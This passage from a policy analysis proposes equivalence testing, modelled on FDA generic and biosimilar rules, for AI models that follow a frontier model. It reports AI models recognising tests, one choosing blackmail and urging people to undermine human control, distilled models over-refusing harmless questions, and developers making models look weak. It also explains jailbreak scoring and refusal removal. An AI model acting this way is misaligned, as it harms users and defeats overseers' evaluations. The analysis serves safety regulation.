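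Other traits change in both directions. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares students distilled from a reasoning model with models that had only the usual training to follow instructions:

- **Privacy improved.** When the prompt included three examples that encouraged the model to reveal private information, the distilled students leaked it 50% of the time, against 97% for the ordinary models.
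- **Bias got worse.** On harmless prompts, the students agreed with stereotypes 10.5% of the time, against 4.9%.
- **Refusals moved to the wrong places.** The students refused 32% of harmless moral questions, against 0.5%. But they declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, where a guess is likely to be wrong.

Errors of this kind are hard for a follower to filter out, because no program can detect a stereotype or an overconfident guess as reliably as it can detect faulty code. Few people look for such changes. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distilled models check whether the student kept the teacher's abilities, but not whether it also acquired the teacher's safety-related traits.

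A model can pass on a preference through data that has no visible connection to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats. If this effect, which the researchers called subliminal learning, worked between any two models, a follower could inherit a leader's hidden faults from data that looked clean.

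Subliminal learning probably doesn't work that widely. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect when teacher and student had started from the same base model, but generally not when the base models differed. Leading followers start from their own base models, so they are unlikely to pick up hidden preferences from Claude or GPT this way. The risk is greater for a company that distils one of its models into another built on the same base. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect is a by-product of training with LoRA. However, some of the clearest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains those results.

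### Accusations against Chinese developers

How far this applies to the best-known followers depends on how much they distilled the leaders' models, if they did at all. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for about 150,000, or roughly 1%. Anthropic said the companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using tools and carrying out long tasks. It traced the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata, and in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

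Anthropic also wrote that models built this way were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. It gave no test results for that claim, but the experiments on refusals make it plausible. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Fortune (2026) discussed the accusation alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors over the books it had used for training.

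The American government made a second accusation in July, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected this and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers interviewed by Shen (*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026) said that the evidence was missing, and some pointed to technical innovations in Kimi K3 that Moonshot could not have got from Claude's answers. Anthropic's February account is more detailed than the government's, but it comes from a competitor, and it shows that someone collected answers but not how much those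 answers improved the finished models.

In September, Anthropic separately accused Chinese laboratories of passing their own customers' prompts to Claude through fraudulent accounts and presenting Claude's replies as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). If that is true, an evaluator testing for equivalence through the follower's paid service might receive some answers from the reference model and so overestimate how similar the two are. CAISI avoids this problem for open-weight models by running the downloaded weights on its own machines.

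### A hypothesis about Kimi K3's hacking scores

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but badly at building attacks. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced help with hacking, so a follower that collected Claude's answers would get many examples of ordinary programming and almost none of attacks. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's safeguards also limited how well the follower's model could learn to build attacks.

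Nobody has tested this hypothesis, and it assumes that Moonshot distilled Claude, which is disputed. Moonshot may just have put less effort into computer security than the American companies did. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern of strong general scores and weak attack-building, and its developer, Z.ai, was not among the three companies Anthropic accused in February. Kimi K2.5 also fits the hypothesis poorly. Moonshot released it during the period of the alleged copying, yet its dual-use capability was similar to that of the leaders. Anthropic's filters also cover biological weapons, so a model that had learned mainly from Claude might have had a gap there too. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, since much dual-use biology is ordinary science that Claude will explain.

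Even if the hypothesis is right, a follower can develop the missing skills without a teacher model. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known weaknesses, beating Fable 5, according to Axios. A regulator who assumed in July that Chinese followers would remain weak at hacking would have been wrong by mid-August.

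### How regulators approve copies of biological drugs

Drug law already has a separate route for copies of large proteins grown in living cells, because nobody can assume these copies are the same as the originals. An aspirin molecule has 21 atoms, while an antibody used against cancer or arthritis has around 20,000. A competitor can give its cells the same genetic instructions and get the same chain of amino acids, but the cells also fold the protein and attach sugars to it, and the results vary with the type of cell, its food and the temperature of the tank. The original manufacturer keeps its process secret. The competitor can therefore show only that its copy is very similar, which is why the copy is called a biosimilar.

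Small differences of this kind can matter. In 1998, the maker of Eprex, a drug for anaemia, changed its own product by replacing one of the ingredients that kept the protein stable. The protein itself was meant to stay the same. Over the next few years, some patients developed antibodies that attacked both the drug and the natural hormone it copies, and these patients stopped producing red blood cells.

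Under the American law of 2010, a biosimilar must be highly similar to its reference, apart from minor differences in inactive components, and must have no clinically meaningful difference in safety, purity or potency. Its maker builds the case in stages:

1. It buys many batches of the reference drug and measures how much they vary among themselves.
2. It compares its own product with them on dozens of properties, such as structure, sugars, impurities and how strongly the protein binds to its target. It examines the properties most likely to affect patients most closely.
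3. It adds animal tests if the laboratory work leaves questions about toxicity.
4. It gives both products to people and compares the amount that reaches the blood and, where possible, an early sign of the drug's effect. It also checks whether patients' immune systems react.
5. If doubt remains, it runs a comparative trial in patients, often several hundred of them, to see whether the two products work equally well.

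The evidence required depends on how much uncertainty remains after the earlier stages. The FDA judges the evidence as a whole, so a good result at one stage does not make up for an unexplained difference at another.

In practice, makers of biosimilars usually had to run the comparative trial. In October 2025 the FDA proposed to drop that expectation for many products. Under its draft guidance, a trial of effectiveness may be unnecessary if both products come from cloned cell lines, are highly purified and can be analysed well; scientists understand how the drug's measurable properties relate to its effect; and a study of blood levels is feasible and relevant. Drugs that act locally, such as injections into the eye, may still need one. According to the FDA, these trials took one to three years, cost $24 million on average, and were less sensitive to differences than the laboratory tests.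 The agency approved its first biosimilar in 2015, so it had a decade of experience to base the change on.

### Whether biosimilars are the better comparison

Biosimilars are a better model for followers than generics. Regulators assume that a different company used a different process, and they require that company to look for the consequences and compare the products on many properties. A similar comparison for GLM-5.2 would have to include science questions, hacking, blunt requests for harm, long tasks with no stated motive, attempts at hijacking, and political questions in more than one language. The model would match on some of these and fail on others, and evaluators could use each failure to decide what to examine next.

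The comparison also shows how a shorter review could save work without assuming that the follower is as safe as its reference. A follower that closely resembled its reference on every property would need little further testing, but one with weak safeguards in biology would need a full assessment of biological risk, much as a biosimilar with an unexplained difference needs a trial.

But two models from different companies have less in common than a biosimilar and its reference, which share a sequence of amino acids. Scientists also know a good deal about which features of a protein affect patients, whereas an evaluator who has a model's weights may still be unable to predict how the model will behave. Researchers have found a few useful links between a model's internals and its behaviour. In many chat models, for example, refusal depends largely on one direction, r, in the long list of numbers,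 h, that represents the text being processed. Replacing h with h + αr makes the model refuse more when α is positive and less when it is negative. This explains why people can remove refusals from open weights so easily, but no comparable link lets an evaluator predict whether a model will deceive its user or help with a disguised attack.

So evaluators have to rely on behaviour, and evidence from GLM-5.2 suggests that good behaviour on one kind of request may not carry over to another. Drug regulators sometimes let a biosimilar tested in one disease be sold for others, because the drug works the same way in each. An AI regulator has no similar reason to treat a model's refusal of 30 questions as evidence of how it would respond to a 300-message attack.

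The FDA recently proposed to stop requiring trials, but only after it had seen over many products that they rarely added anything to a careful laboratory comparison. That history is a reason not to go straight to a short review for AI, where direct tests of safeguards keep finding differences that capability scores did not predict. A regulator could begin as the FDA did, by putting a number of followers through both a comparison and a full assessment and recording how often the comparison alone would have been wrong. It could then drop the full assessment for the kinds of risk on which the two regularly agreed.

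## How equivalence would be defined, measured and tested

To compare a follower with its reference model, a regulator would first have to decide what counts as a match and how sure it needs to be. The FDA has had working answers to both questions for generic pills for more than 30 years. Its statistical methods carry over to AI models with little change, but deciding what to measure is harder, and comparing rare failures takes an enormous amount of testing.

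### Why finding no difference is not enough

In an ordinary statistical test, researchers assume that two products are the same and reject that assumption only if the data strongly contradict it. This works well when a company wants to show that a new drug beats a placebo, because a small or careless study will probably find no difference, and the company then gets no approval.

A company that wants to show that two pills are the same has the opposite incentive, because a worse study improves its chances. If it tests six people and their results vary widely, it will probably find no significant difference, which it could present as proof that the pills match.

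Bioequivalence testing therefore starts by assuming that the products differ too much, and the company has to rule that out. The method in the FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft that the FDA made final in May 2026, goes like this:

1. Volunteers take both products in random order, and staff measure the peak and total exposure for each.
2. Statisticians take logarithms of the results and calculate the ratio of the generic's average to the original's.
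3. They test whether the data rule out a ratio of 80% or less, with a 5% risk of error.
4. They test separately whether the data rule out a ratio of 125% or more, again with a 5% risk.

The generic has to pass both tests for peak exposure and for total exposure. Statisticians usually check this by calculating a 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% at each end, and seeing whether all of it lies between 80% and 125%.

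The limits of 80% and 125% are equally far from 100% in proportional terms, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. The FDA describes them as a clinical judgment that a product outside this range should not be on the market, and they were not derived from a formula.

Suppose 24 volunteers take part, the generic's average is 95% of the original's, and one person's results typically vary by 20% from one occasion to the next. The interval is

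ln(0.95) ± t × s × √(2/n)

where n is 24, s is the within-person variation on the logarithmic scale (0.198), and t is 1.717, a standard value for a study of this size. That gives −0.051 ± 0.098. Converted back into ratios, the interval runs from about 0.86 to 1.05, and the generic passes.

If the within-person variation doubles to 40% and everything else stays the same, the interval widens to between 0.79 and 1.15, and the generic fails. An ordinary test would have found no significant difference in either study.

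The limits don't let a generic deliver 20% less of the drug. In the first study, the whole interval would have fit only if the measured average had been between about 88% and 113%.

For some drugs, such as the blood thinner warfarin, the gap between a useful dose and a dangerous one is small. For these drugs, the FDA has volunteers take both the original and the generic twice, and sets a tighter limit based on how much the original varies from dose to dose. ifeed's *Bioequivalence*, an online guide, gives 90% to 111% as an example of such a limit. The generic must also pass the usual 80% to 125% test, and it must not vary much more from dose to dose than the original does. An equivalence margin can therefore depend on how much harm a small difference would do. For AI models, a regulator could set a tighter margin for help with biological weapons than for help with phishing emails.

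### The antidepressant that failed at full strength

In December 2006 the FDA approved Budeprion XL 300 mg, a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL. Nobody had compared its 300 mg tablets with Wellbutrin XL's. Volunteers had taken the 150 mg versions instead, because high doses of bupropion, the active ingredient, can cause seizures. FDA policy at the time allowed the company to extrapolate from those results.

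The 150 mg tablet passed, but only narrowly on one measure. When volunteers took it on an empty stomach, its peak concentration was 89% of the original's, with a confidence interval of 80.3% to 98.2%. It reached that peak in two to three hours, compared with five to six for the original. The rules set no limit on timing, and the FDA considered the difference clinically unimportant.

In the first half of 2007, the FDA received 85 reports of problems after patients switched to the generic. In 78 of them, the drug had stopped working. The FDA's *Review of Therapeutic Equivalence*, from April 2008, attributed this to the depression itself. Depression returns within a month in about 5% to 8% of patients who stay on an effective drug, so 500 to 800 of every 10,000 people who switched would have got worse anyway. This explanation was reasonable, but it would have fit the complaints equally well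 if the tablet had been faulty.

The FDA had asked the companies to test the 300 mg tablet in patients who had complained, but the companies could not recruit enough patients and gave up in late 2011. By then the FDA had decided to sponsor its own study in 24 healthy volunteers. The results came in August 2012, and the tablet failed on both the rate and the extent of release. The maker asked the FDA to withdraw the approval it had granted nearly six years earlier.

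Four other generics had reached the market through the same extrapolation. The FDA asked their makers to test the 300 mg tablets directly. The FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013) reports that three passed and Watson's failed. The agency now generally wants companies to test the highest strength they plan to sell, according to its *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026).

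AI evaluators extrapolate in much the same way when they use short, cheap tests to predict what a model will do on long tasks. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's blunt malicious requests but none of the long attack-building tasks. To do the equivalent of testing the highest strength, evaluators would give both models the longest tasks, the best tools and the largest budget a serious attacker could afford.

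### How much worse is acceptable

Drug companies use non-inferiority tests mostly when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. These tests allow a new product to be slightly worse than an existing one. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how to set the margin, which is how much worse the new product can be.

Statisticians first estimate, from earlier trials against a placebo, how much good the existing drug does. The margin can't be larger than that whole effect, or a useless drug could pass. Regulators then decide how much of the benefit it is acceptable to lose. For example, if an antibiotic cures 30 more patients in every 100 than a placebo does, and regulators want to keep at least two-thirds of that benefit, the margin is 10 percentage points. The new drug passes if the 95% confidence interval for its shortfall stays below 10 points.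 A drug whose interval runs from 2 to 8 points would pass, even though the trial showed it was worse than the existing drug.

The trial also depends on the assumption that the existing drug worked this time, which researchers can't check without a placebo group. If most of the patients had a virus, neither antibiotic would help, and the two would look equally good. The FDA calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity". For products such as skin creams, where a placebo is usually acceptable, the FDA recommends including a placebo group and requires both products to beat it.

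This guidance covers effectiveness, and the FDA says it does not apply to safety. Its rule for margins would also give absurd results for AI safeguards. Suppose a reference model complies with 90% of harmful requests with its safeguards off and 2% with them on, an effect of 88 percentage points. A follower required to keep half of that effect could comply with 46% of harmful requests. The margin should instead depend on how much harm can still get through.

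The placebo group is a more useful idea. Evaluators could create an equivalent by running the same requests on a version of each model with its safeguards off. If the unprotected versions produced nothing harmful either, the test would be too weak to compare the safeguards. The European code already expects evaluation teams to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

### A definition for AI models

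A follower would have to show two things for each kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its capability must be no higher than the reference model's, and its safeguards must be no weaker, each within a margin. Both are non-inferiority tests, so a follower could be less capable or better protected by any amount. In symbols:

C(follower) − C(reference) < δ₁, and H(follower) − H(reference) < δ₂

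C is a model's score on dangerous tasks without its safeguards, H is the share of harmful requests that succeed against the model as released, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the two margins. The follower passes only if the upper confidence limit is below the corresponding margin for both C and H. Evaluators could compare propensities, such as how often a model deceives its user, in the same way as H.

The FDA already compares safeguards in opioid tablets, some of which are made hard to crush or dissolve so that they are harder to snort or inject. If a generic were easier to abuse, people would seek it out. The FDA's *General Principles for Evaluating the Abuse Deterrence of Generic Solid Oral Opioid Drug Products* (2017) therefore recommends that makers of generics show that their tablets are no easier to abuse than the original, separately for swallowing, injecting, snorting and smoking. Being very hard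 to inject doesn't make up for being easy to snort. By the same logic, refusing every question about biology wouldn't make up for a follower's willingness to help hackers.

A generic tablet can use a different design from the brand-name drug because it is judged only on its performance. Judging the safety of AI models the same way would address the complaint that a duty to match the leader's safety forces followers to copy its safeguards one by one.

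Some safe models would fail under this definition. A small model that answers every request but can provide almost no information about viruses would fail on safeguards, though it could hardly help anyone make a weapon. A regulator could avoid this by skipping the safeguards test when a model's capability is below an agreed level. A follower that is slightly more capable than its reference but much better protected would fail too. That seems tolerable, because a model that fails a comparison would only need the full assessment for that risk.

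### How many prompts it takes

Suppose both models comply with the same share, p, of harmful requests. To show that the follower is not worse by more than δ, evaluators need roughly this many prompts for each model:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a follower that is worse by exactly the margin. The 0.842 gives a follower that really does match an 80% chance of passing. Here are the results when the margin is half of the rate itself:

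| Harmful requests that succeed | Margin, in percentage points | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | about 2,400 |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | about 9,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | about 49,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | about 495,000 |

Better safeguards are harder to compare, because each tenfold improvement takes about ten times as many prompts to check. Fewer prompts are needed when the follower is clearly better than its reference. If the follower complies with 1% of requests and the reference with 2%, about 460 prompts per model are enough to show that the follower is not worse by more than one percentage point.

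In the earlier invented example, Larkfield's testers attacked each model 200 times. Heron gave way six times and Finch five. Finch looks slightly safer, but the one-sided interval for Finch's rate minus Heron's has an upper limit of about 2.2 points, so the data are compatible with Finch giving way 5% of the time and Heron 3%. With a margin of one point, Finch would fail for lack of evidence.

A model that refuses every harmful request in a test may still comply with some in use. If it refuses all of 3,000 harmful requests, evaluators can be 95% confident only that it complies with fewer than about 0.1% of such requests. A service that received 10,000 harmful requests a day could therefore still comply with about ten of them. CAISI's set on cyber misuse has 30 requests, and a model that refused them all could still have a true compliance rate of 9.5%.

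Capability tests have the same problem, since hard tasks are expensive to build and tests seldom include many of them. The Chrome test used on Kimi K3 has 41 tasks. If each task were scored pass or fail and both models passed about half, a 90% interval for the difference between them would extend about 18 points either way, treating the two sets of results as independent. Comparing the models task by task would narrow this to about 11.5 points if they disagreed on a fifth of the tasks. Narrowing it to two points would take about 1,350 tasks with task-by-task comparison, or 3,400 without it.

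Published error figures can make such tests look more precise than they are. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the Chrome tasks, with a standard error of 0.9 points. An error that small probably covers only the variation between repeated runs, and not the variation that comes from which 41 tasks are in the set. About two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3 and put GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same benchmark. Many people would not accept a difference that large between two models as negligible.

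Large numbers of prompts need automatic grading, and graders make mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers as harmful, a model that complies 0.1% of the time will appear to comply about 1.1% of the time, and one that complies 0.5% of the time will appear to comply about 1.5% of the time, so a fivefold difference in risk will look modest. People could check every flagged answer by hand, which would mean reading about 540 answers from the better model in a test of 49,000 prompts, but they would still miss any harmful answers that the grader had passed.

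### Attackers look for the weakest point

All these calculations compare averages, but an attacker needs only one method that works. Two models could both have an average failure rate of 1% across 1,000 ways of disguising a harmful request. The first might comply 1% of the time for every disguise, while the second always complies for ten disguises and never for the rest. Someone who tries one disguise ten times on the first model has about a 10% chance of success. Once somebody posts one of the ten working disguises online, anyone can use it to get past the second model every time.

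For generic opioid tablets, the FDA asks the company to find the most effective way of tampering with each product before comparing them, because the generic and the original may have different weak points. The tests go in tiers, from simple methods to ones that take more skill and effort. If the original offers no real resistance in a tier, the FDA recommends no further comparison there. Applying that last step to AI would leave a serious gap, because a follower would have nothing to match wherever the reference model's own safeguards had failed.

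CAISI's tests of safeguards also use the strongest of a set of known attacks for each model. Picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates how often that attack works. If 30 jailbreaks each really work 5% of the time, and evaluators try each on 30 prompts, there is about an 85% chance that the best one will appear to work at least 13% of the time. In its hijacking tests, CAISI avoided this exaggeration by choosing the strongest attack on one set of scenarios and measuring its success rate on another.

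Tests with known attacks measure only how well a model resists those attacks. CAISI used an automated search to find new ones, recording the success rate of the best attack found after each attempt. It repeated the search five times to see how much the results depended on luck. A regulator could require a follower to withstand about as many attempts as its reference model under the same search. This would measure how much work an attacker has to do, which probably matters more than an average over prompts that few attackers would use.

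### Repeated prompts and repeated tests

The sample sizes above assume that each prompt gives evaluators new information. In practice, evaluators often write a limited number of scenarios and use software to produce variations. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ is how strongly the results of those versions are correlated, from 0 to 1. If 2,400 prompts consist of 120 scenarios in 20 versions each, and ρ is 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 230 independent prompts. Writing more scenarios helps much more than adding versions, and evaluators should at least use the corrected number when they calculate the interval.

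Testing each risk separately creates another problem, because a follower that really matches its reference becomes more likely to fail at least one test by chance. The European code's four risks would need at least eight tests, one of capability and one of safeguards for each. If the follower has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it has only a 17% chance of passing all eight. Raising that to 80% would require about a 97% chance of passing each test, which roughly doubles the number of prompts, from 2,400 to 5,000 in the first row of the table. A regulator could reduce the testing needed by accepting results for each risk separately, as the European code does, so that a failure on one risk doesn't undo passes on the others.

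Letting a company choose which results to submit would be a worse way to relax the rule. A follower whose safeguards are worse by exactly the allowed margin has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If its developer can run the test ten times with fresh prompts and submit the best result, the chance rises to 40%. Drug companies must submit every bioequivalence study of the same formulation, including pilot studies and failures, and the FDA expects them to explain each failure. An AI regulator could copy that rule and also require developers to register their tests in advance.

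### Unequal effort

A developer applying for a shorter review has a reason to make its model look weak, because a model that scores higher than the reference does not qualify. It could do this without cheating, by giving the model a plain prompt, few tools and little time to think. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without Z.ai's short recommended prompt, which only tells the model how to lay out its answer. A drop of that size could hide a real lead over the reference.

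Weak testing and tests that are too easy both tend to make two models look more alike than they are. For example, GLM-5.2 scored close to the leading models on CAISI's competition mathematics test but far from them on building attacks.

The best remedy is to have one team test both models, each with the settings that suit it best. The team can first check its set-up by reproducing scores the developer has published, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2 on two benchmarks. A regulator can also compare the scores a company submits with those it advertises to customers. If a submitted score is much lower, the company should have to explain the difference.

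Evaluators still have to define equal effort. Giving both models the same number of tokens shows which is more skilful. If both get the same amount of money instead, a follower that costs a tenth as much gets ten times as many attempts, which is closer to an attacker's situation. This second comparison is less favourable to cheap models, but it counts the risk created by their low price. A regulator could ask for both and base its decision on the stricter result.

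### Models that recognise a test

Unlike drug molecules, some AI models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better because of it. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, looked for this in scenarios that give a model the chance to do something clearly wrong, such as blackmail. Agarwal read 100 of Kimi K3's transcripts. In every one, the model had written that it was being tested, and in 53 it named Anthropic, the company behind this family of scenarios.

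Other models recognised the tests, or at least said so, much less often. The rate was 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and zero for GPT-4o. If a follower recognises nearly every test and its reference recognises few, the follower may look better behaved in a comparison than it would be in ordinary use. The figures are from one auditor, though, and they count only what a model writes down, so a model that shows no reasoning could recognise a test without being counted.

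Recognising a test did not reliably make Kimi K3 behave well. In one set-up, it recognised the blackmail test 91% of the time and still chose blackmail in 22% to 26% of runs, depending on how Agarwal graded them. In a scenario about leaking information, it recognised the test only 36% of the time and never leaked anything. So a regulator can't discard every result in which a model mentions a test, and can't assume that the rest are genuine.

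Evaluators can make tests more realistic by building them from real work, with ordinary files, interruptions and dull details. They can avoid well-known published scenarios, which may have been in the model's training data. They can also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. With access to the weights, they can try to suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether behaviour gets worse, though this may have other effects on the model too. Monitoring after release is a further check, because customers' requests are not tests. But as the bupropion complaints showed, user reports can be hard to interpret without a controlled study.

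### The model or the service

Agarwal tested Kimi K3 in two forms. One was Moonshot's own service, with the model's reasoning switched on and a filter in front of it. The other was the published weights on another company's computers, with reasoning off and no filter. The results hardly look like those of one model:

| Test of Kimi K3 | Moonshot's service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chose blackmail | 4% | 22–26% |
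| Tried to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refused harmful requests | 98% | 86.5% |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

The last row suggests that the filter was blocking harmless requests along with harmful ones, so a test of refusals through the service mostly measured the filter. Agarwal changed the filter, the reasoning and the host at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the other rows. Still, if Moonshot had applied for a shorter review based on tests of its own service, the regulator would have learned little from the result about the version that anyone could download.

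A partial solution is to test safeguards on the versions the public gets, as CAISI does. An equivalence rule could require such a test for every form in which a developer releases its model, and judge the developer by the worst result.

Even that is too generous for open-weight models, because people can remove their refusals. CAISI describes its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model, since its testers used only prompts. The relevant test would compare what the follower can do with its refusals removed to what a determined attacker can get out of the reference with its safeguards on. If the reference is well protected, an equally capable open-weight follower would nearly always fail, though a much less capable one might pass.

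### What "negligible" could mean

Someone still has to turn the European rule's "negligible margin of error" into a number, and there are several ways to do it.

The loosest reading treats a difference as negligible if it is within the test's noise. This repeats the mistake that bioequivalence testing was designed to avoid. With 41 tasks, a follower could score 17 points higher than its reference and still be within the noise, and a company could make almost any lead count as negligible by running a smaller test.

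A fixed limit, such as two percentage points, would be easy to apply, but the same gap matters more when the rate is low. A rise from 50% to 52% is probably unimportant, but if a model's success rate at a very hard attack rises from 1% to 3%, an attacker gets three times as many successes for the same effort. Limiting the odds ratio, similar to the 80% to 125% rule, would work better. With a maximum ratio of 1.25, a follower could score up to 55.6% if the reference model scored 50%, but only about 1.25% if the reference model scored 1%.

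A third approach is to base the limit on how much the reference model's own results vary. For some laboratory tests on drugs, the FDA looks at whether the generic differs from the original by much more than two samples of the original differ from each other. Evaluators could test the reference model several times, on different days and with different sets of tasks, and treat a difference between the two models as negligible if it was no larger than the reference's usual variation. The regulator would have to fix the test conditions, since sloppy repeat tests would vary more and widen the limit. The comparison also would not show whether a difference of that size was dangerous.

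The reading closest to the rule's purpose would allow the largest difference in score that would not materially help an attacker. Nobody can calculate that reliably yet because, as METR said, there is no clear way to translate benchmark scores into real-world harm. A regulator would have to use expert judgment, as the FDA did when it set its limits of 80% and 125%. But the FDA could draw on experience of how patients respond to different amounts of a drug, and AI evaluators have very little comparable experience.

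Whichever number a regulator chose, the simplest way to build in the code's safety margin would be to apply that number to the upper confidence limit instead of the measured score. With 41 tasks, scores near 50% and no allowance for higher capability, a follower would have to score about 18 points below its reference to pass. A follower that nearly matches its reference could not do that, so its developer would have to pay for a much larger test or accept a full assessment. The code's "light-weight" benchmarks would therefore rarely be enough for a model marketed as almost as good as its reference, though they would be enough for one that is clearly weaker.

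## Whether a follower can get the information it needs about the reference model

To show that its model is as safe as the reference model, a follower needs evidence about both, but it controls only its own. A generic drug maker can buy the reference drug from a wholesaler, and it doesn't need to see the confidential evidence about that drug because the FDA has already reviewed it. A company that wants to match a leading AI model usually can't get that model's weights, and in most cases no regulator has found the model safe.

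### What the originator gets in return

The generic company names the reference drug in its application, and the FDA relies on its earlier conclusion that the drug is safe and effective. The originator paid for the trials behind that conclusion, and in return the 1984 law gives it time on the market without copies.

If a drug contains a new active ingredient, the FDA may not accept a generic application for five years, or four if the applicant challenges a patent. New trials that support a change to an existing drug earn three years for that change. The originator can also regain up to five years of patent life that it lost to testing and review. A rival that runs its own full set of trials can apply sooner, because this kind of exclusivity protects the evidence. Protecting the molecule is the job of patents, which have their own procedure:

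1. The originator lists its patents on the drug, and the FDA publishes the list in a register known as the Orange Book.
2. The generic company either agrees to wait until a patent expires or states that the patent is invalid or that its product doesn't infringe it.
3. If it challenges a patent, it must notify the owner. If the owner sues within 45 days, the FDA generally has to hold back final approval for 30 months, unless a court rules sooner.
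4. The first company to file a challenge can get 180 days on the market before the FDA approves later challengers.

Congress also protected the right to run the comparison. In April 1984 a federal court had ruled that testing a patented drug to support an application for a generic version infringed the patent. The new law reversed that, so generic makers can finish their studies before the patents expire. Some brand-name makers later refused to sell them samples, often citing safety programmes that restrict who may handle a risky drug. Since 2019 generic makers have been able to sue for the right to buy samples at a market price.

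### Who would be paid in AI

Five years of exclusivity would last longer than any AI model stays near the frontier. Even a much shorter period would delay some followers and not others. A three-month wait would not have delayed GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind the models it matched on short security tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days behind on Raschka's count, would have had to wait nearly four more weeks to use the shortcut.

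A leading AI developer would also have less to be compensated for than a drug company. Trials make up much of the cost of a new drug, whereas the AI developer spends far more on computing and staff than on tests for dangerous capabilities, which it would have to run for its own release anyway.

American pesticide law is a closer fit. The company that first submits safety data on a new ingredient gets ten years of exclusive use of that data. After that, and until the data are 15 years old, a later applicant can rely on them if it offers to pay part of the cost. If the two companies can't agree on a sum, an arbitrator sets it, and the dispute doesn't delay the later product. An AI version could drop the exclusive period and keep the payment. If a full assessment cost $4 million (an invented figure) and four followers relied on it, each of the five companies would pay $800,000 under an equal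 split.

Legislators would have to announce this use of the leader's safety data before the leader submitted the data. In a 1984 case brought by Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that confidential safety data can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep the data confidential and then uses them to approve a competitor's product. Companies that submitted data after the law explicitly allowed that use had no such claim.

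The patent procedure would work badly for AI. AI developers protect their methods mainly by keeping them secret, so they would have few patents to list. Their main complaint is distillation, and a regulator could make each follower declare whether it had trained on the reference model's answers. But whether a model was distilled doesn't determine whether it is safe, so the courts could settle that dispute separately. The procedure's 30-month delay would also outlast several generations of models.

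### What a follower can learn as a customer

A follower can open an account with the leader and send it prompts, but the terms of service at both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to develop competing models. The leader may be unable to tell a safety comparison from training on the answers. A rival that sends thousands of requests about weapons and hacking and stores the answers looks like it is misusing the model or distilling it. By the earlier calculation, comparing two models that each comply with 2% of harmful requests takes about 2,400 prompts per model. If the leader's monitoring works, the leader will close the account long before the follower has sent that many.

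AI followers have no equivalent of the 1984 exemption for testing. A legislature could write one that lets a follower register a test in advance, requires an independent laboratory to hold the answers, and forbids the follower from training on them.

Even with unlimited access, the follower would see the reference model only with its safeguards on. Refusals and filters lower the reference model's scores on dangerous tasks, so the follower's model may look more capable than the reference when it isn't. That mistake costs the follower money but doesn't endanger the public. The follower can also underestimate the leader's safeguards, which is more dangerous. It can count refusals, but it can't see how the leader checks customers or how staff investigate suspicious patterns across many accounts, so its model might match every refusal and still be much easier to misuse.

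### Which rivals' models could qualify in Europe

A follower can most surely meet the European code's condition of "sufficient visibility" by having everything about the reference model that a full assessment would need. Besides the weights, that could include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, the version with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data and past test results. Samwald and colleagues want evaluators to have all of these where appropriate.

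A company without all of this could still argue that it knows enough, and allow a wider safety margin for what it doesn't know. The code gives no example of partial information that would be sufficient. These are the main candidates for a follower looking for a reference model from another company:

| Possible reference | What the follower would have | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A leading closed model, such as Claude or GPT | A customer account and published reports | No weights, and no access to the version without safeguards |
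| The same model, with a contract | Whatever the leader agrees to share | The leader has little reason to agree |
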